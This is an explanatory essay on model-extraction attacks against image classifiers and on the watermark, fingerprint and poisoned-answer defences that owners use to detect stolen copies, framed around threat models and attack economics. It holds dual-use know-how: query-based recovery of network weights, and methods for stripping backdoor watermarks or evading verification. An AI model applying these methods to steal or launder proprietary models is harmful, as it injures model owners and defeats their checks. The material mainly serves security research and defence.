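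This worst case is useful to an owner who cannot predict which attack they will face. However, it covers only capabilities from existing attacks and assumes the attacker sees at most probabilities, so a service that returns gradients could face a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues also define the risk as the highest fidelity an attack can reach, so the attack they rate as riskiest may produce the copy that the owner recognises most easily.

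### What each attack needs

In the watermark study, Lukas and colleagues record two requirements for every attack: access to the source model and data. *Domain data* are unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the training data. *Labelled data* are inputs from that same distribution, with ground-truth labels for up to a third of them. *Transfer data* are labelled images from a different distribution, here the public collection Open Images.

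| Attack family | What the attacker does | Access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preprocessing | Compresses, blurs, flips or adds noise to each customer's image before the stolen model classifies it | Parameters | None |
| Modification without ground-truth labels | Prunes, rounds, shifts or reorders the weights, or resets the last layer and retrains on the source model's answers | Parameters | Domain |
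| Modification with ground-truth labels | Fine-tunes on correct answers, or embeds a second watermark on top of the owner's | Parameters | Labelled |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on the source model's softened scores | Parameters | Domain |
| Retraining and its variants | Trains a new model on the API's answers, sometimes with a different architecture or a pre-trained start | Queries | Domain |
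| Knockoff Nets | Trains a new model on the API's answers to images from another domain | Queries | Transfer |

Every extraction attack in this list does without ground-truth labels, although the fingerprint paper adds one that mixes such labels with the source model's answers. For modification, the need for labels has a simple mathematical cause. When a network trains with softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class i is

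p_i − y_i

where p_i is the model's probability for the class and y_i is the target. If a thief fine-tunes the stolen classifier on its own probabilities, p_i equals y_i for every class, so the gradient is zero and no weight moves. The thief can bring in correct labels, which differ from the model's answers. Otherwise the thief can reset the last layer to random values, so that the altered copy has something to learn from the original's answers.

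Some modifications leave the stolen model's behaviour unchanged. If a thief swaps two neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes the same function as before. Lukas and colleagues use this attack against DeepSigns, a watermark that the owner reads from the activity of hidden neurons. The attack does not reduce accuracy, but it would not work against the fingerprint, because the reordered network gives the same answer as before to every image.

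### Accuracy comes free to one attacker, a fresh start to the other

A thief with the parameter file starts with the source model's full accuracy and a perfect match to the fingerprint key. If the threshold is 75%, the thief must push the match below that without losing more than five points of accuracy.

A black-box attacker, such as a customer, starts with a new network that escapes verification but classifies no better than chance. Training on the company's answers has to raise its accuracy to at least 87%, but the same training tends to make the network match the company's model more closely, which makes verification harder to escape. A white-box attacker already has the company's accurate model and has to change it enough to escape verification.

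A thief who trains a new network from scratch leaves behind any evidence stored in the owner's weights, but may not escape evidence based on the model's behaviour. If the owner used Uchida and colleagues' method to write a 256-bit message into one layer's weights, the new network won't contain it, and reading it there should give about 128 matching bits by chance. A fingerprint instead tests the model's behaviour, which an extraction attack copies. For this reason, Lukas and colleagues designed their fingerprint mainly to withstand extraction, and they expected it to withstand modification of the model as well.

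Someone with the file can also query the model without being billed or monitored, and can compute gradients and softened scores that the API never returns. They can therefore carry out a customer's attacks as well, which is the basis for claiming that security against a better-informed attacker covers weaker ones. However, some defences don't affect an attacker who has the file. DAWN, a watermark in the 2021 study, makes the server deliberately mislabel a small share of its answers, and the owner later looks for those wrong labels in suspect models. Someone who runs the stolen file bypasses the server, so they never receive the wrong labels.

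### Recovering the parameters through queries

A customer who could work out the exact parameters from the API's answers would become a white-box attacker without breaking into anything. This is possible for some networks because of the non-linear function between their layers. That function is commonly ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two cases, the whole network is a linear function of its input. Where a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

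Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and a single hidden neuron:

f(x, y) = 4 × max(0, 2x − 3y − 1) + 5

The attacker knows the network's form but not its numbers. With y fixed at 0, the output stays at 5 while x increases, then starts to rise at x = 0.5. The neuron switches on there, so (0.5, 0) is a *critical point*. The attacker now takes a small step forwards and backwards from this point in several directions and computes

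bend = (output ahead + output behind − 2 × output at the point) / step size

On a straight line this is zero. Here the output at the point is 5, and steps of 0.1 give the following results.

| Direction | Output ahead | Output behind | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| x only | 5.8 | 5.0 | 8 |
| y only | 5.0 | 6.2 | 12 |
| x and y together | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4 |

The bends are 8 and 12, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. The bend in the combined direction is 4, which is 12 − 8 rather than 12 + 8, so the weights have opposite signs and are proportional to (2, −3). The neuron's input must be zero at (0.5, 0), so the bias is −1 on the same scale. The attacker cannot tell 4 × max(0, 2x − 3y − 1) from 8 × max(0, x − 1.5y − 0.5), but this doesn't matter because they are the same function.

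When no other neuron is active, the output is flat on the side where the neuron is off. In a larger network, other active neurons can make the output slope on both sides, so it is harder to tell which side is the off side. Both max(0, u) and max(0, −u) produce the same bend, because they differ only by the linear term u. Attackers therefore recover each neuron's weights up to a sign and determine the sign in a separate step. Once they know the first layer completely, they can compute its output for any input, treat the second layer as the new first layer, and continue.

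In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov demonstrated a working attack that they compare to cryptanalysis, in which an attacker recovers a secret key by choosing inputs to a cipher and studying the outputs. Their largest target was a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters. They recovered it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. At the 2016 price, the queries would have cost about $1,500.

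Carlini and colleagues make strong assumptions. Their attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the raw output, computed with 64-bit precision. An API that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, would rule out the tiny steps that the method needs. The researchers consider only one assumption fundamental, which is that the network is piecewise linear. A network with a smooth function in place of ReLU would have no sharp bends to find.

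Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers the number and width of the hidden layers along with the weights, though it still uses raw outputs. One of its methods guesses a layer's width and tries to recover the next layer. If the real width is 16 and the guess is 20, the recovered weight vectors end in four zeros. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore weak protection for networks of this kind.

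### Labels alone, and the limits on size

An API that returns only "cat" or "dog" hides the bends in the model's scores, but the border between the two labels also bends. The two classes' scores are equal along the border, and because both scores are piecewise linear, the border consists of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find points on the border by testing images between a known cat and a known dog, then measure the border's direction on each side of a bend. The attacker can recover a neuron's weights by combining measurements from many bends.

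*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind that in theory yields a functionally equivalent copy from labels alone. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, but the computation needed to find the signs grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) replaced that step with one whose computation grows only polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

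*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this holds for every network. Some neurons are active for almost every input, so an attacker rarely sees them switch off. One such neuron can stop the attack, and observing it switch off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

A complete label-only attack on trained deep networks came later still. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the inventors of the polynomial-time attack relied on direct access to the network's internal states when they tested it on trained models, and that a later black-box demonstration used a network with artificially constructed weights. The paper's method determines the signs from measurements the attacker has already made, without further queries. On a digit classifier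 with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this step got 506 of 510 signs right.

They ran the complete attack only on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. If these networks take all 784 pixels of a digit image as input, they have about 14,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This shows that the recovery works across the input space, but it does not directly measure agreement on handwritten digits.

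Attackers who see raw outputs can extract somewhat larger models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites an earlier extraction of a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. It also describes attacks on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, that recovered the final layer through an API but not the layers beneath it. Depth has been another limit. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that earlier work had recovered weight vectors, before the sign step, in networks of at most three layers, and extended the method to deeper ones.

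An attack that works on one network may fail on another. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack privileged access to gradients, hidden activity and even the target's parameters, but it recovered no ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest network. With Leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, it recovered between 51 and 57. They also explain why a copy that predicts the same labels need not have the same parameters.

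*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the polynomial-time query attacks do not apply to its targets, which are larger convolutional networks that compute with 16-bit numbers. It describes an extension of these attacks to networks that are not fully connected, but the extension uses electromagnetic measurements of the hardware to learn which neurons are active. An attacker who can take such measurements has more than black-box access but does not hold the parameters.

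A customer's realistic attack on the company's image classifier is still to train a surrogate on its answers. Even a thief who recovered the exact model would have to modify the copy to escape recognition.

### What the owner can see

Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint paper assumes that the owner has full access to the source model but can send the suspect model only a limited number of queries. It also assumes that the owner does not know the suspect's architecture, the attack that produced it or the data the attacker used. These assumptions are sensible when a thief sells the model through an API, because the owner sees only what any other customer sees.

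The owner has to make up for this ignorance by guessing what copies and independent models look like. Lukas and colleagues train 18 surrogates and 18 reference models of their own and score each candidate input x by

score = (share of surrogates that give the target label) × (1 − share of reference models that give it)

An input enters the fingerprint only if it scores at least 0.95. If all 18 surrogates and one of the 18 reference models give the target label, the score is 1 × 17/18 = 0.944, which is too low. An input therefore qualifies only if every surrogate and no reference model that the owner has trained gives the target label.

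All 36 models have the same architecture as the source, but the attacker may choose another. The researchers hypothesize that a good score on these models carries over to unseen ones. This seems to hold better for copies than for rivals, since unseen reference models still often matched the key.

The owner's one secret is the key. An attacker may know how the verification scheme works without knowing the key, and Lukas and colleagues designed some attacks for this situation. One of them is based on reversing the sign of every filter in a layer, which would erase the message that Uchida and colleagues' method stores there. Reversing the signs completely would ruin the classifier, so the attack shifts the weights part of the way and then repairs the accuracy with further training.

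Other threat models give the verifier much more. *REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes a third-party verifier with the parameters of both the source model and the suspect, and unlimited computing power. The verifier can feed the same image to both models and measure the distance between their outputs at an inner layer, which are not available through an API. But this comparison requires both models to have the same architecture, so it does not work on a copy trained with a different one. Reordering the neurons in a stolen model file would also increase the distance, unless the verifier first matched them to the neurons in the source model.

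Three of the eleven watermarks in the 2021 study also require the suspect model's parameters, while the other eight need only its answers. A verifier with the parameters has more to examine, but a thief who sells only API access will not hand them over voluntarily. An owner who depends on such a test first needs a court order or the seller's cooperation, and may have to justify the demand for parameters with evidence from queries alone.

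## Why security against a better-informed attacker covers weaker ones

A thief who has the company's parameter file can also carry out the attacks available to a customer. Lukas and colleagues generalise this in their fingerprint paper. A better-informed attacker can ignore the extra information and use any method open to a less informed one, so a defence that withstands the better-informed attacker also withstands the other. In their watermark study, they apply the same reasoning to data, ranking an attacker with some correct labels above one with only unlabelled images.

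This would save an owner a lot of work, because they could make one claim about the best-informed attacker instead of a separate claim about each of the others. The principle is sound, but it depends on conditions that experiments on model theft often fail to meet.

### The proof

Let S be everything the stronger attacker holds and W everything the weaker one holds. Suppose some procedure f turns S into W. For the thief and the customer, f runs the stolen classifier on the customer's photographs. An attack takes what an attacker holds and produces a surrogate. The attack's success rate is the probability that the surrogate is accurate enough and escapes verification.

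1. Take any attack A that works from W.
2. Define an attack B for the stronger attacker: compute f(S), then run A on the result.
3. Since f(S) = W, attack B produces the same surrogates as A with the same probabilities, so the two success rates are equal.
4. This works for every A, so best success rate from S ≥ best success rate from W.

If no attack from S succeeds more than 5% of the time, then no attack from W does either. The contrapositive is often more useful. If a customer has an attack that succeeds 90% of the time, the thief has one that succeeds at least as often, regardless of the results of experiments with other attacks.

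The proof still holds if customers choose each query based on earlier answers, because the thief can run the classifier on each new photograph as A submits it.

A defence that fails against a better-informed attacker may still work against weaker ones. For example, a thief may defeat it by slightly altering the stolen file, even if every customer fails to defeat it.

### Conditions

Security against a better-informed attacker covers a weaker one only if both have the same goal and face the same test from the owner. Suppose researchers let a customer's copy lose five points of accuracy but a thief's altered file only one. A surrogate that loses three points then counts as a success for the customer but a failure for the thief, so a defense that stops the thief may not stop the customer. The tests must match because removing a watermark that the owner reads from a suspect's parameters is a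 different problem from evading a fingerprint that the owner checks through an API.

The attackers must have equal resources apart from information. Computing f takes time, so if the thief's time is limited, a little less of it is left for running A. Lukas and his co-authors remove this difficulty by giving the attacker unlimited computing power. A lack of photographs is a harder problem, because a thief who has none cannot compute the answers that a customer with 50,000 would receive.

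The procedure f must exist. It does when the API returns exactly what the parameters produce, but some owners change the answers on the server.

Finally, the owner's claim must cover every attack from S, including attack B, even though B uses little of what the thief holds.

### Attackers who cannot be ranked

An insider who copies the parameter file can round or reorder the weights immediately but, without photographs, has nothing to run the classifier on. A customer who has 50,000 suitable photographs but no file can train a copy. That customer cannot work out the weights from the classifier's answers, except for the small networks whose parameters researchers have recovered through queries. Each attacker lacks something the other has, so security against one does not cover the other.

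Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a *partial order*. Two kinds of access (parameters or queries) and four kinds of data (none, unlabelled domain images, domain images with some correct labels, and labelled images from another domain) give eight possible attackers. Of the 28 pairs they form, 12 have such a gap, meaning that neither attacker can reconstruct what the other holds.

None of the eight attackers is stronger than all the others either, because domain images and labelled images from another domain cannot replace each other. To cover all eight with one security claim, an owner has to imagine a ninth attacker who has the parameters and both sets of images. Zhang and colleagues similarly gave one black-box attacker the combined capabilities of all the existing ones.

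The watermark study includes attackers who cannot be ranked. Lukas and colleagues gave a third of the training images to attackers who had the source model's parameters and modified it. Attackers who extracted the model without its parameters got all the images, because extraction needs more data. On CIFAR-10, a third is about 16,700 images, but retraining from scratch needed at least 20,000 or so to succeed. The attackers with the parameters therefore had too few images to retrain from scratch, although the other attackers could. Those with the parameters did have enough images to retrain from a pre-trained network, which needed only about 5,000.

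### Surviving some attacks

The most common mistake is to test a few attacks that require the model's parameters and then claim security against every attacker who has them. The invented success rates below illustrate the problem.

| Attack | Customer | Thief with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not possible | 4% |
| Pruning | Not possible | 7% |
| Retraining on the model's answers | 90% | 90% |
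| Best available attack | 90% | 90% |

An owner who tests only fine-tuning and pruning and sees a highest success rate of 7% has found only a lower limit on what the thief can achieve. This doesn't show that white-box attackers rarely succeed. The owner also can't cite the proof to claim that customers must do worse than 7%, because the proof compares the entries in the last row, and the owner has measured neither of them.

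The usual vocabulary encourages this mistake. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if it *needs* the parameters, so retraining counts as a black-box attack even though a thief who has the parameters can also use it. A table that lists attacks by their minimum requirements is useful for planning experiments, but a white-box attacker can also use the attacks in its black-box rows.

Also testing retraining would correct the owner's figure, but it would not establish a limit, because someone may later invent a better attack. Experiments can refute a claim about all attacks, or make it more believable by failing to refute it.

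The contrapositive also applies to the fingerprint designed by Lukas and his co-authors. It survived fine-tuning and pruning, except pruning so severe that the copy was too inaccurate to count. It did not survive adversarial training from scratch, which a customer with domain images can carry out, so the better-informed attacker in their threat model can remove it too. They report this failure openly. Their claim that the fingerprint is robust to modification covers only the modification attacks they tried, not every attack by someone who holds the parameters.

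### Watermarks that survived modification but not queries

Several early watermarks are *backdoors*: the owner trains the source model to give preset wrong answers to a secret set of trigger images. The trigger can be a fixed piece of text stamped on ordinary photographs, a fixed pattern of noise, or a collection of abstract pictures unrelated to the task. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger images and counts the preset answers. These watermarks survived their designers' tests with pruning and fine-tuning. Yossi Adi and co-authors wrote that a backdoor is hard to remove without knowing the trigger set.

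Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, removed all three kinds of watermark with an ordinary extraction attack. They split the training images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST (handwritten digits) into one half for the owner and one for the attacker. The attacker used the marked model to label the second half, then trained a new network from random weights on those labels. The researchers counted a watermark as fully removed only if the new network gave the preset answers no more often than random guessing would, which is 10% of the time with ten classes.

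The attack works because the attacker's photographs contain no triggers. The marked model's answers to them are sensible and reveal almost nothing about how it would respond to a stamped photograph, so a copy trained only on those answers is unlikely to acquire the backdoor. Pruning and fine-tuning, by contrast, start from weights that already contain it.

The attack was also much cheaper than the designers had expected. Jialong Zhang and co-authors, who proposed watermarks of all three kinds, had argued that stealing a model through its API takes about 100 queries per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that would be 100 million queries, or $50,000 at Google's 2016 price. Shafieinejad and colleagues needed 20,000 to 30,000 queries for a network of more than a million parameters, which would have cost at most $15. The earlier estimate grew with the number of parameters, but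 an attacker who just wants a good classifier needs only enough labelled images to learn the task.

Adi and co-authors defined security through a game much like the irremovability game. Their attacker receives the marked model itself, a source of correct labels and the preset answers, and wins by producing an accurate model that the owner's test does not flag. The extraction attack used only the marked model's answers to images from the same domain, yet it won this game, as the proof predicts. Tests with fine-tuning and pruning had missed it because they covered only some of the attacks the game allows.

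Shafieinejad and colleagues also built a faster attack for a thief who has the model's parameters. It first trains the stolen model with a penalty on large weights, which damages the backdoor and slightly lowers accuracy, then restores the accuracy by fine-tuning on the original model's answers. As with resetting the last layer, the damage gives the stolen model something to learn from those answers, so the thief needs no correct labels. The earlier finding that backdoors survive modification therefore held only for the modifications that researchers had tried.

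The experiment made this second attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. The researchers decided when to stop training by checking how many trigger images still produced the preset answer, which a real thief cannot do without the trigger set. They suggest that a thief could instead train a detector to distinguish marked models from unmarked ones, and they demonstrated one on MNIST. But building the detector requires training many accurate models on correct labels, and somebody who can do that has little reason to steal a model. The extraction attack does not have this weakness, because the researchers used accuracy on the attacker's own data to decide when to stop its training.

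### False answers that exist only in the service

Some defences leave the model alone and change what the API returns. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, place an extra component between the model and its customers. For each image, it does the following:

1. It computes a 256-bit keyed hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same image and secret key.
2. It compares the first half of the hash with a cut-off. If the number is below the cut-off, which happens for fewer than one image in 200, the customer gets a false answer.
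3. It uses the second half to decide how to shuffle the highest probabilities, which determines the false answer.

If the owner falsifies one answer in 200, a customer who sends 50,000 photographs gets about 250 false answers. A large enough network trained on all the answers will memorise many of the false ones. In tests by Szyller and colleagues, surrogate models trained in the ordinary way often reproduced nearly all of 250 false answers. The owner registers each customer's false answers in advance, so matching them to a surrogate's answers also identifies the account behind the theft.

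The proof fails at step 2 for DAWN. The secret key is not among the model's parameters, so a thief with the file cannot tell which photographs would have received a false answer or what that answer would have been. Therefore no procedure f turns the file into the customer's view.

The thief doesn't need those answers anyway. Before accepting a claim, the judge in DAWN checks that every registered false label differs from the source model's own answer. An unaltered stolen file always gives the source model's answer, so it matches none of the 250 false labels, whereas an innocent rival would probably match a few by making the same mistakes. DAWN would therefore clear an exact copy of the company's model, and the owner would need a fingerprint or some other evidence to recognise it.

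Here the thief does better than the customer, but lacking f can also leave the supposedly stronger attacker worse off. Suppose the company's service averages five networks and reaches 92% accuracy, and a thief steals one of the five, which reaches only 86%. A customer who trains on the averaged answers might get a copy with 89% accuracy. If a copy has to reach 87%, only the customer has an accurate enough surrogate so far.

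The simplest repair is to assume that the thief also has a customer account. The thief's view then includes the customer's view, so f just ignores the file, and the proof works again. Alternatively, the owner can assume that the thief has taken everything on the server, including DAWN's key. Both repairs require "white-box access" to mean more than possession of the parameters.

Even the repaired proof does not show that DAWN is secure against customers. The proof applies only to schemes that are secure against the thief, who is the stronger attacker, and DAWN is not one of them. Its protection against customers has to be tested separately. In the watermark study, Lukas and colleagues found a query attack that removes DAWN's watermark by averaging the answers to several cropped or flipped versions of each photograph.

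*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also poisons the answers, but does so by changing the classifier's parameters. The defenders replace the classifier's last layer with a "honeypot layer" and train it in rounds. In each round, a small network learns from the honeypot layer's answers, as a thief's copy would. The defenders then search for a single pattern that, when added to an image, pushes this small network towards a chosen class. Finally, they adjust the honeypot layer so that it still answers ordinary images like the original but gives the chosen class for images containing the pattern.

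A customer's copy learns the same weakness from the probabilities, although the customer never sees the pattern. The backdoors that Shafieinejad and colleagues removed had no such connection to the model's ordinary answers. On four image datasets, the pattern produced the chosen class in copies 56.99% to 92.35% of the time. The owner can use the pattern to identify a copy or to make it fail on demand.

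Whether the proof applies to HoneypotNet depends on which file the thief takes. The deployed model includes the honeypot layer, so a thief who copies it can reproduce every answer a customer would receive, which means f exists. A thief who copies an older backup gets the original last layer and cannot reproduce the poisoned answers, but has a clean model.

Wang and colleagues note that the backdoor is confined to the honeypot layer, which they count as an advantage because the rest of the model stays clean. But a thief with the deployed file and some correct labels could also discard that layer and train a new one on top of the clean part, which customers can't do. The paper's threat model assumes black-box access, so it doesn't cover this thief.

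### The case for and against a worst-case attacker

An owner might reasonably object that few real thieves have the parameters, unlimited computing power and plenty of suitable images. Demanding security against such an attacker could lead the owner to reject a defence that would stop most actual thefts. If nine out of ten thieves are customers and the tenth steals the file, a defence that detects 80% of the customers' copies and none of the stolen files catches 72% of all thefts. Another that detects 30% of both catches only 30%. Judging by the worst case alone would still favour the second defence, because it detects some stolen files and the first detects none.

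Guo and Potkonjak, who proposed a watermark based on stamped content, made a related argument. They wrote that training on another model's answers takes about as many resources as ordinary training, so anyone able to do it could have built their own model. Shafieinejad and colleagues reply that this leaves out the resources needed to prepare and label the data, which they consider comparable to those needed for the training itself.

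The main argument for assuming a worst-case attacker is that the resulting security claims last longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that risk estimates based on past attacks become too low as attacks improve. This happened with backdoor watermarks. Similarly, the estimate that an attack needs 100 queries per parameter proved too high by a factor of more than 3,000 within about a year. The 80% in the owner's calculation is equally vulnerable to new methods if it describes only those that customers use today.

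However, a worst-case claim lasts longer only if it covers all attacks. For neural networks, the evidence is usually experimental, and experiments become outdated however powerful the assumed attacker is. Assuming a better-informed attacker helps mainly because researchers then try attacks they would otherwise have ruled out.

Owners can also consider cost separately from security, as Lukas and colleagues do in the watermark study. Training a standard network on ImageNet from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost $43. Extracting a copy by starting from a pre-trained network took 23 hours and cost about $10. They conclude that assuming an attacker has limited computing power would be unrealistic for such models, and add that no theory guarantees that the attacker's learning problem is hard. Cryptographers can make this assumption because breaking a good cipher would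 take an infeasible amount of computing power. An owner whose model costs millions to train may get some protection from the limits of an attacker's budget, but should state the budget they assume so that others can check it against falling computing prices.

The objection about rejecting useful defences is also much weaker if owners make a separate claim for each kind of attacker. DAWN can claim protection against customers without claiming any against insiders, and that may be enough for a company that guards its parameter file well. The 72% and 30% in the example come from this kind of breakdown, combined with a guess about who the thieves are. The guess is the weakest part, since an owner rarely learns how many thefts went unnoticed.

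Even a worst-case attacker must lack something. In the game that Adi and co-authors defined, the attacker can request correct labels. Taken literally, this lets the attacker win trivially by ignoring the marked model, training an independent one on correct labels and submitting that. Adi and co-authors therefore limit either the attacker's running time or its access to correct labels. Lukas and co-authors leave computing power unlimited, so their threat model depends on the shortage of labels.

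## Why steal instead of train: the shortage of labels

The attacker in the fingerprint paper by Lukas and colleagues has photographs of the right kind and unlimited computing power. If the attacker also had a correct label for every photograph, they could train a classifier and would not need to steal one. The paper therefore assumes that ground-truth labels are limited. The attacker may have no reliable source of them, as with medical images, or may find it too expensive to pay people for them. The watermark study by Lukas and colleagues makes the same assumption for the same reason.

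The shortage of labels, like most limits in a threat model, restricts what an attacker can do, but it must also be a reason to steal a model instead of training one. Checking whether it is requires knowing what a thief saves and how many labels an honest competitor needs.

### Turning photographs into a training set

A customer with 50,000 unlabelled photographs can turn them into a training set by using the API's answers as labels. The company's classifier gets about 92% of new photographs right, so roughly 4,000 of the labels will be wrong.

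These errors don't necessarily do much harm. In the fingerprint experiments, the source model scored 89.30%, and networks of four different architectures trained on its answers scored between 89.22% and 90.91%. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the source model had already trained on the same photographs. A network usually fits its training images much better than new ones, so its answers probably contained fewer errors than a real customer would receive.

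### What the thief saves

For someone who already has the photographs, stealing through the API is cheaper than honest training if

n_q × p_q + T_copy + r × F < n_l × p_l + T_own

The left side adds the cost of n_q queries at p_q each, the cost of training the copy, and the expected penalty, which is the probability r of getting caught times the resulting loss F. The right side adds the cost of n_l labels at p_l each and the cost of training an independent model.

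A thief who trains the copy from scratch does the same computation as an honest rival with the same number of images. T_copy and T_own are then equal and cancel:

n_q × p_q + r × F < n_l × p_l

So this attacker saves only on labels. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network learns faster from a source model's answers than from true labels. With 30% of the training images, the network needed about as many passes over the data with the model's answers as with true labels.

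A thief who takes the parameter file and modifies it pays only for getting the file and altering it, not for labels or full training. The savings on computing depend on the model. In the watermark study, training a standard network on ImageNet cost $43. Labels for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would cost $51,200, more than a thousand times as much, at the four cents per label that Shafran and colleagues give for Amazon's annotation service in 2024.

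The table below makes the comparison for a customer, using Amazon's price for labels and Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. These prices come from different years, and the $5 fee for a specialist is invented, so the amounts are only illustrative. The last column gives the penalty that would cancel the saving if the thief had a 10% chance of getting caught.

| Case | Images | Buying labels | Buying answers | Saving | Penalty that cancels it |
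|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, training from scratch | 50,000 | $2,000 | $25 | $1,975 | $19,750 |
| Everyday photographs, starting from a public pre-trained network | 5,000 | $200 | $2.50 | $197.50 | $1,975 |
| Specialist images, training from scratch | 50,000 | $250,000 | $25 | $249,975 | about $2.5 million |

The saving on everyday photographs is so small that a modest risk of a lawsuit should deter a rational thief. Stealing could save enough on specialist images to justify a considerable risk, although a specialist service would probably charge more per answer than Google did. The owner can eliminate the saving on each image by charging as much for an answer as a label costs, which for everyday photographs would be 80 times Google's price.

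Shafran and colleagues instead divide the $2,400 that Amazon would charge to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images by the number of queries in an attack. By this measure, an attacker who sends 3,000 matching images breaks even at 80 cents per query. But this overstates what the attacker should be willing to pay, because 3,000 images yield a much worse model than the owner's. Annotators would label those 3,000 images for $120, so the attacker should pay no more than four cents per query.

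### How much the photographs matter

The customer in these examples already had suitable photographs. Shafran and colleagues tested what happens without them, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy. The attacker could send 50,000 images, the size of the training set. Some came from the training set, and the rest were either random noise or photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a public collection.

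| Images sent | Copy's accuracy, trained on probabilities | Copy's accuracy, trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 matching, 49,500 noise | 47.24% | 26.43% |
| 500 matching, 49,500 house numbers | 75.33% | 68.14% |
| 5,000 matching, 45,000 noise | 82.56% | 81.31% |

With only 5,000 matching images, the copy reached 79.21%, so the 45,000 noise images added little more than three points. The copy made with 25,000 matching images reached 92.09% and was the only one here within five points of the source model.

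Shafran and colleagues use a simple example to explain why house numbers can teach a network about cats and trucks. In their example, a classifier separates two classes with a straight line through the origin. Only the part of the line that crosses the region of real inputs matters to the thief, but since the slope is the same everywhere, two queries from anywhere are enough to find it. If the owner bends the line outside that region, a thief who doesn't know where the real inputs lie has to learn the bends too. That takes at least six queries if the owner adds one extra line on each side, or ten if the owner adds two.

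The researchers then did something similar to real classifiers, replacing the source model's answer with a plausible but false one whenever its confidence fell below a set level. This made unrelated queries so much less useful that the copy's accuracy fell towards, and sometimes below, what the matching images alone would have given. An owner could defend a model this way, though honest customers with unusual photographs would also get false answers.

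Their estimate of how rarely a random image looks like a real input is less convincing. They count an image as realistic if the classifier is at least 90% confident about it, and report that only 0.00001% of random images pass. That figure depends on dividing the classifier's scores by a temperature of 2. At the ordinary temperature of 1, 59% of random images pass, so the test seems to measure the classifier's confidence more than the image's realism.

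The best-known attack with unrelated images is *Knockoff Nets* (2019), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz. It sends images from a large public collection to the API, regardless of what they show, and trains on the answers. Nguyen and colleagues count it among the works that showed extraction was feasible even with irrelevant public data. In the fingerprint paper, Lukas and colleagues later found that its simplest version, which picks the images at random, produced less accurate copies than attacks with more closely related images. Their original classifier had an accuracy of 89.30%. Copies reached 89.22% with the original CIFAR-10 images and 87.06% with CINIC, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, but only 84.55% with *Knockoff Nets*.

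The gap grows on harder tasks. On 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, the source model scored 55.70%, retraining on matching images gave 53.10% and *Knockoff Nets* gave 47.40%. In the watermark study, Lukas and colleagues used 1.7 million pictures from the Open Images collection and could not produce an accurate copy of a full ImageNet classifier. They conclude that access to domain data is crucial. *Knockoff Nets* also took considerably longer than retraining on matching images, because it trained on more images.

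### Inventing the photographs

In data-free extraction, the attacker sends the API images from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. Early versions trained the generator to produce images on which the copy and the source model gave different answers. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the source model's answer would change if the image changed slightly. Someone with the model's parameters can calculate this, but a customer has to estimate it by sending slightly altered versions of the same image, which takes many queries.

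Later versions avoid these extra queries by training two or more copies and looking for images on which the copies disagree, which the attacker can do without contacting the API. At least one copy must then be wrong about the source model, so the image is worth a query. A second term in the objective rewards the generator for covering all classes equally.

The method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2025, MetaDFME, tackles a remaining problem. The generator keeps changing, so each round of training presents the copies with a different kind of image, and their accuracy swings up and down. MetaDFME first adjusts the generator by two trial steps and uses the adjusted version to invent the images for that round. It then moves the permanent generator only part of the way:

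new parameters = old parameters + ε × (adjusted parameters − old parameters)

where ε sets how far it moves. The generator thus keeps the features that stay useful from round to round, and its images change less abruptly.

Nguyen and colleagues compared MetaDFME with DisGUIDE, which also trains several copies, and with a 2021 method by Truong and colleagues. The 2021 method received probabilities, while the other two received only labels.

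| Method | Queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and co-authors | 30 million | 59.09% | 24.26% |
| DisGUIDE | 10 million | 81.82% | 50.21% |
| MetaDFME | 10 million | 85.24% | 56.42% |
| Source model | – | 95.55% | 77.28% |

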